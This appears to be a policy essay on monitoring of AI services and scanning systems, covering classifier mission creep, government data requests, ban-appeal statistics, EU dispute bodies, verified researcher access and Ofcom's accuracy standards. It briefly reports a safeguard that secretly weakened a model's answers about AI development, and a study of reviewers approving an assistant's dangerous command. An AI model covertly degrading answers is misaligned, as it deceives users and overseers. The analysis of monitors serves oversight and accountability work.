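Cryptography can make a list easier to trust without making it public. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) describes three methods. The first lets outside groups certify that they approve a list. The second lets a company prove that a particular lawful picture, such as a well-known protest photograph, is not on it. The third would eventually notify users of false matches. The methods work with existing designs for private matching, so Apple's plan could in principle have included them.

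Checks by outside groups would do little against the attack that Jain and colleagues demonstrated. The groups would approve the altered picture because it looks like child abuse, and the hidden function is in the software. An auditor could expose that function by running photographs of the target through the scanner, but would first have to guess who the target was. Apple's two-organisation rule would be a bigger obstacle, since the attacker would have to get the same altered picture onto both lists.

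Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot settle whether people should trust the list or the software. Proving what is on a list now also doesn't prevent a parliament from changing the law later.

### New tasks for AI classifiers

The monitoring of AI services has already expanded in at least one documented case. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, described in early 2025, screened for help with weapons of mass destruction. By June 2026, the classifiers on Fable 5 also covered hacking, distillation and some work on advanced AI, and the biology monitor covered much ordinary science. Anthropic has since added biology and AI-development classifiers to Opus 5.5, its model for everyday work.

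Most of these additions fit the original aim of preventing serious harm, but the classifiers for distillation and AI development also protect Anthropic from competitors. The company defended its restriction on AI development partly by pointing to its ban on building competing systems with Claude, though it also cited security. Still, less than a year and a half after introducing the method to guard against weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic began using it to enforce a commercial rule, which is the strongest documented example of mission creep in AI services.

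Governments can also influence what a classifier blocks. Anthropic added a classifier to block the Amazon researchers' technique while export controls were keeping Fable 5 off the market. The timing suggests government pressure but does not prove that officials chose what the classifier should block.

At OpenAI, the consequences of a flag have grown more than the list of topics it flags. A flag for violence could already lead to a user losing their account. It is now more likely to lead to a police referral, because the company has looser referral criteria, and since July 2026 it can also lead to an alert to a teenager's parents. Harsher responses need more accurate flags, so this kind of expansion can harm innocent people even if the software does not change.

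The scope of monitoring has also shrunk at times. Anthropic narrowed its biology rules in August 2026 and then relaxed its cybersecurity rules for Fable 5.1. These changes contradict the strongest version of the mission-creep argument, that monitoring only ever grows.

### Longer storage and more requests from governments

Anthropic keeps everyone's Fable prompts and outputs for 30 days. In August 2025 it also began asking users of its consumer apps to let it train models on their chats. For those who agreed, it lengthened storage from 30 days to five years, partly to improve the classifiers that detect misuse. A search warrant for such an account could cover about 60 times as much chat history as before.

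Courts can also lengthen storage. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered new chats until late September. Abelson and colleagues had expected copyright owners to go to court over scanning, but these publishers went to court over stored conversations, and people who had deleted their chats had no say.

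Governments have also asked OpenAI for more data. The 2025 figures come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, and the 2026 figures come from its transparency page.

| Type of request | July to December 2025 | Of these, OpenAI disclosed data | January to June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content, such as a name or payment details | 224 | 146 | 620 | 2.8 times |
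| Content, such as chats and files | 75 | 62 | 146 | 1.9 times |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 | 2.8 times |

The table leaves out US national security requests, which OpenAI may report only in broad ranges. For the second half of 2025 the range was 0 to 249.

User growth probably explains only part of the increase. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025, and it would have needed about 2.2 billion half a year later for user growth alone to account for the rise in non-content requests. People may also have used it more often and for more private matters, and police may have learned that chats can be useful evidence.

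OpenAI's own reports to NCMEC are another likely cause of the rise in non-content requests. The company sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, and a police officer who receives one may well ask OpenAI who owns the account. Non-content requests rose by 396, so one request for every 320 reports would account for the whole rise, without monitoring having been put to any new purpose.

The figures show that governments are making more requests, but they are weak evidence of mission creep. A warrant for one suspect's chats is the kind of targeted search that critics of mass scanning usually recommend, and there was only about one content request for every 5.5 million weekly users. A breakdown by offence would be more informative, because requests could spread from murder and child abuse to protests or immigration with little change in the total.

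OpenAI does not grant every request. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. Longer storage still matters, because a company can't hand over chats it has already deleted.

### New harms and open announcements

AI companies can reasonably defend their new monitors as responses to real threats. Models became much better at hacking between 2025 and 2026, so classifiers that detected only weapons of mass destruction would have missed a growing danger. Anthropic had found 24,000 fraudulent accounts being used to copy Claude before it launched Fable with a classifier against distillation. OpenAI set up its channel for investigating violent users after the Las Vegas explosion.

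The companies also announced most of these changes, while Green Dam's makers did not announce their political keywords. The announcements allowed critics to object. The safeguard that secretly weakened Fable's answers about AI development lasted only a day after the launch because Anthropic had described it in a public document.

An announcement is a weaker check than a vote. EU governments needed the European Parliament's consent to renew a permission that had one stated purpose and an expiry date, and for several months they did not get it. Anthropic can add a category to its classifiers at any time, and users usually learn of it afterwards.

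Adding a classifier produces more false positives, even when everyone supports the addition. Suppose a service runs one classifier that wrongly flags 0.05% of requests. Someone who sends ten requests a day will be wrongly flagged about once every 200 days. If the company adds nine more classifiers with the same false positive rate, and each makes its mistakes on different requests, that person will be wrongly flagged about once every 20 days.

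## What the evidence says about appeals, human review and accuracy standards

Each added classifier wrongly flags more people, and a user who wrongly loses an account can usually do little except appeal. Anthropic has published two years of figures on its bans and appeals. The first two rows of the table come from Anthropic (2025) and its August 2025 update, and the last two from Anthropic (2026) and its July 2026 update. The percentages are calculated from the company's rounded counts.

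| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of bans appealed | Overturn rate | Overturned, as share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

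### What 42,000 overturned bans can show

The overturn rate stayed around 3 or 4% for a year and a half and then rose to 10.6%, while the number of bans grew almost eightfold. Anthropic may have banned more carelessly as it banned more people, its reviewers may have become more generous, or the mix of bans may have changed. In 2025 Anthropic described the bans as penalties for breaking its usage policy. In 2026 it also cited its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. Someone banned for seeming to be in the wrong country may be able to prove where they live, which is easier than proving what they meant by a question.

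Two simple estimates of the error rate differ by a factor of almost 30. The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.37% of all bans in the latest period. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would be wrong.

The true error rate probably lies between the two figures. As with Meta's appeals, innocent users are more likely to appeal than guilty ones, but not all innocent users do. Reviewers also make mistakes, so the rate could fall outside that range.

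The published figures of 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans don't show how many appeals came from innocent people or how many of those succeeded. If 26,000 came from innocent people, reviewers would overturn 42,000 bans by restoring 90% of those accounts and wrongly restoring 5% of the others. They would also overturn 42,000 if 84,000 appeals came from innocent people and they restored only half of those accounts and none of the others.

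An audit of randomly chosen bans would resolve most of this uncertainty. In a sample of 1,000, auditors would find about 106 wrongful bans if the true rate were 10.6% and about four if it were 0.37%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They would have to hear from the users as well as read the logs, because the logs may not contain the facts that would clear someone.

The totals also provide almost no information about the most serious accusations. Even if each of Anthropic's 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026 concerned a different banned account, those accounts would be only 0.13% of the bans.

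### Outside appeals in the European Union

Social media platforms reverse a larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users challenge decisions against their content or accounts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in two years and won 30% of the time. Meta reversed 2.3% of appealed decisions about child abuse material in 2024. These rates can't be used to rank the companies by accuracy, because people may be far more willing to challenge the removal of a joke than an accusation about child abuse.

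The DSA also lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a member state, normally for free. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and decided 10,285, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193. In the other 7,378, the platform did not provide the content, so Appeals Centre Europe found for the user by default.

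Its headline overturn rate of 59% excludes defaults, and including them would raise it to 88%. The 59% also combines false positives with missed violations, since many users complained about content that a platform had left up. The relevant rates for false positives are 52% for removed content and 35% for suspended accounts.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that another body, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded. The rate was 72.1% where it carried out a substantive legal review. The authors work for User Rights and for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in showing that outside review is needed, though they also report some figures that are unfavorable to the system.

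Winning an appeal, for example, often doesn't change what the platform does. Platforms handled the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases overall, but the rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Complainants eventually got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta.

A second review by the platform can help. User Rights forwards the complainant's explanation to the platform at the start of a case, and platforms then changed their own decision in 35.8% of completed cases. The rate was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. Some platforms may have learned something new from the explanation, while others may just have wanted to close the case.

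The outside bodies exclude some of the people who may need them most. Appeals Centre Europe does not take cases about CSAM or hacked accounts. The Hungarian body also rejected complaints about accounts suspended after a hack, because it saw no separate decision to challenge. Someone framed through a hacked account could therefore have nowhere to go except the platform and the courts.

### Which AI services the EU rules cover

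Appeals Centre Europe covers six social media platforms and no chatbot. The DSA applies unevenly to AI services. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people in the EU who use its search function at 159.1 million. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the service's risks, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Researchers might use that access to study wrongful flags, but it does not give banned users a right of appeal.

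That right applies only to online platforms, which the DSA defines roughly as services that spread users' content to the public. The text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* places the duty to handle complaints on "providers of online platforms". Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* likewise limits outside dispute settlement to the Google services that count as platforms. A private chatbot conversation isn't published to anyone, so it fits the definition poorly.

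Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. If regulators accepted this, ChatGPT users would have a stronger claim to the same redress as Facebook users. Vermeulen and Lemoine still consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

The companies' own reports are vague about what is covered. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ordinary ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom chatbots, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. It says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions". Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) applies to "some aspects" of Claude.ai and notes that the European Commission's reporting forms don't always suit such a service.

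Comparing these reports with those of social media platforms would be risky. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, so a high number of suspensions could consist largely of warnings. It also counts two actions when it both removes an item and closes the account.

### What reviewers see and how long they have

Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts. In each, it asked the platform for the last piece of content that had supposedly broken the rules. By the end of March 2026, it had received the content and made a decision in fewer than 150 of these cases. Some platforms replied that they couldn't find the content. Others sent the short description from the user's profile, which was of little use.

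User Rights had the same problem. In cases where a platform was supposed to supply the restricted content, the body had to decide without enough information for a full review 66% of the time. Eder and colleagues report that some platforms struggle to trace a decision through their own systems. If so, the platform's own reviewers may also have incomplete records when a user appeals.

A reviewer who has the content can correct some errors easily. In December 2025 a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the picture was blurred where Meta's rules required it. Appeals Centre Europe compared the picture with the rule and recommended restoring it, and Meta did so in March. The picture was enough to settle that case, but the deciding evidence for the fathers whom Google reported was a doctor's request, which a reviewer could not have seen in the pictures.

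Reviewers at an AI company have the advantage of access to both the user's words and the model's replies. They still can't tell whether the user is a novelist, whether the account is shared or whether a harmful request came from a doctored template. The user can supply this information in an appeal, but only if they know what they are accused of. A user who is told only that they broke a policy has to guess what to explain.

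Time also limits human review. Spending ten minutes on each of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would take about 70 people working full-time for six months. Spending an hour on each would take more than 400. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans before they took effect would take about 2,000 people at ten minutes each. Software therefore probably made most of the decisions to ban, although one investigator can close thousands of linked fraudulent accounts at once.

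There is little direct evidence on how far reviewers defer to a monitor's verdict. The closest is an Anthropic experiment in which most paid testers approved an obviously dangerous command from a coding assistant. Approving a coding assistant's actions is different from judging a person, but the experiment shows that people doing routine checks can quickly start approving things without properly checking them.

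Review could lose most of its benefit if reviewers defer to the automated system. If 100 of 1,000 flags are correct, careful reviewers who confirm all of those and dismiss 95% of the rest would leave 45 innocent people under suspicion, and 69% of the confirmed flags would be correct. If the same reviewers accepted half of all flags without checking, about 470 innocent people would remain under suspicion, and only 17% of the confirmed flags would be correct. A company could measure deference by secretly adding cases known to be innocent to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they confirm.

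### Verifying biologists and security researchers

Review and appeal correct wrong flags afterwards, while verified access tries to prevent them by establishing who users are before they ask anything. For example, Mythos, the form of Fable with looser safeguards, is still open only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security teams can also apply to use more of the hacking skills of the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models, and biologists can apply for similar access through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

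Verification works by changing the base rate of attackers among flagged users. Suppose a biology classifier flags 100,000 honest researchers and ten attackers, so that about one flagged person in 10,000 is an attacker. The company then offers verification, and 90% of the researchers pass but only one of the attackers does.

| | Honest researchers | Attackers | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
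| Everyone the classifier would flag | 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Verified, and now exempt | 90,000 | 1 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Not verified, and still flagged | 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,100 |

False positives fall by 90%, and each remaining flag is about nine times as likely to be right. The classifier itself hasn't changed.

The gain depends entirely on attackers failing the check more often than researchers do. If attackers also passed 90% of the time, verification would leave the odds in both groups unchanged and give nine attackers a model with weaker safeguards. This is a serious concern because Anthropic, in explaining its biology safeguards, cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. A scientist in such a programme may have a real degree and laboratory and a plausible project. Verification is likely to be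 much better at stopping lone amateurs, who have none of these.

Verification uses evidence that is harder to fake than a claim typed into the conversation. A company can also withdraw access from a verified organisation that misuses it, and knows whom to ask about a suspicious request.

In return, researchers give up privacy. The company learns their identity, their employer and, from their requests, what they are working on. A list of people who study dangerous pathogens or unpatched software flaws would be valuable to a spy or a criminal. A researcher who asks about a sensitive subject under a verified name may also worry more about being wrongly flagged, because it would affect their career as well as their account.

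A student, a retired virologist or a volunteer who maintains open-source software may be as honest as a drug company's staff but have no organisation to vouch for them. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, a guide from a company that sells AI services to the drug industry, described the life-sciences programme as invite-only after the September release. People who aren't invited still get the weaker model for professional work in virology or drug design. The guide advises laboratories to record which model answered and when a fallback occurred, and to repeat any important analysis, which takes time even when the classifier makes no mistake.

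Delay also matters. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results from the company's Mythos and Opus models while its most capable model blocked life-science research and the access programme for scientists had not yet started. The company could therefore show the value of the work before most biologists could do it themselves.

### Britain's minimum standards for scanners

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom order an online service to scan public posts for terrorist content, and public or private messages for child sexual exploitation and abuse. Ofcom can require a particular tool only if the tool meets minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) contains the draft standards it sent to the government in May. The government published the final version on 4 September as *Minimum standards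 of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

Under Ofcom's draft, a developer submits written evidence, and Ofcom or an assessor it appoints grades each answer. Robust and comprehensive evidence earns 5 points, evidence with notable limitations earns 1, and missing or misleading evidence earns none. The assessor adds up the points and converts them to a score out of 100 for each of four principles: technical performance (T), fairness (F), robustness (R) and maintainability (M). The overall score is

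0.3T + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.1M.

A tool needs at least 60 overall and 60 on each principle. It also needs at least 40 on each objective within a principle, except the objective for performance metrics, where it needs at least 80.

That objective requires developers to measure the false positive rate but sets no maximum. The score reflects how well a developer has documented that rate, so a tool with a well-documented rate of 1% could outscore a far more accurate tool whose developer tested it badly. At a rate of 1%, nearly every flag on ordinary private messages would be wrong.

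Ofcom published five sample questions for the performance objective, and the first asks for the false positive rate. A developer who scored zero on that question and full marks on the other four would have 20 points out of 25, exactly the 80% needed to pass. Ofcom would probably not let this happen, since it calls the rate a mandatory metric and says that the questions may change, but the scoring rules alone don't prevent it.

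Ofcom has a reasonable case for not setting one maximum rate. The tolerable rate depends on how common violations are on a service and what happens after a flag, and Ofcom doesn't know either when it accredits a tool. It plans to consider both when deciding whether an order to a particular company is necessary and proportionate, which leaves a great deal to its judgement. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* makes a similar complaint about separate draft guidance, in which Ofcom tells companies to balance false positives against missed violations. The article argues that a rule has to be clear enough to count as law before anyone asks whether it is proportionate.

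### Who supplies the test data

The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime in Britain, wanted test sets with a stated ratio of illegal to harmless content, which would have let readers work out precision. It also suggested testing every tool on the same data, including real abuse images. This would have made the results comparable, but the agency asked who could lawfully supply and store such a collection.

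Ofcom decided not to require testing of detection tools, either by their developers or by an independent body. It argued that if developers ran the tests, it would have no easy way to know whether they had processed the data to improve their results. This is a good objection to developer-run tests, but it supports independent testing. Ofcom had offered independent testing as an optional second stage in its 2024 proposals and then rejected making it mandatory, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

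The sample questions partly make up for this. A developer gets full marks on the first question only if an independent party has verified the results on large and varied data, with separate figures for different languages and kinds of content. Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, had asked for independent evaluation of the developers' evidence, warning that a false positive could wrongly associate a person with terrorism or child abuse. But a developer can make up lost marks on other questions, so it can pass without independent verification of its error rate.

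Accreditation also covers a product only as it was when assessed, and even a small later change to a threshold can multiply the number of false positives. Cyacomb, which makes scanning software, asked how much a developer could change a tool before it needed accrediting again, and Ofcom has deferred that question.

Ofcom can't order a company to use a tool that fails the accuracy standards, but the standards don't stop a company from choosing to use it. They also offer nothing to a person whom an accredited tool wrongly flags. Ofcom had issued no orders by February 2026, when the standards did not yet exist, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices*.

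Other accuracy rules and targets differ on the same points:

| Rule or target | Limit on false positives | Test data | Who checks | If a monitor falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK standards, in Ofcom's draft | None, but developers must measure the rate | The developer's choice | Ofcom or its assessor | Ofcom can't require it, but companies may still use it |
| EU temporary law on message scanning | No number, but companies must publish error rates | Real decisions, which each company counts in its own way | European Commission | Companies with incomplete figures kept scanning |
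| Apple's 2021 plan | One in a trillion per account | 100 million photos and about 500,000 pornographic pictures | Apple | Apple could raise the threshold |
| Anthropic's 2025 weapons classifiers | At most 0.5 percentage points more refusals in longer chats | A public collection of real chats | Anthropic | Anthropic rejected the setting |

Only the two companies set themselves a numerical limit, and no outsider could enforce it. The British and European rules are legally binding but set no numerical limit, and they cover only a small part of what AI companies monitor. Ofcom's orders can cover only terrorism and child abuse content on search engines and on services where users share content with each other. A classifier that blocks biology questions, or one that flags a conversation for possible referral to the police, doesn't have to meet the British or the European standard.
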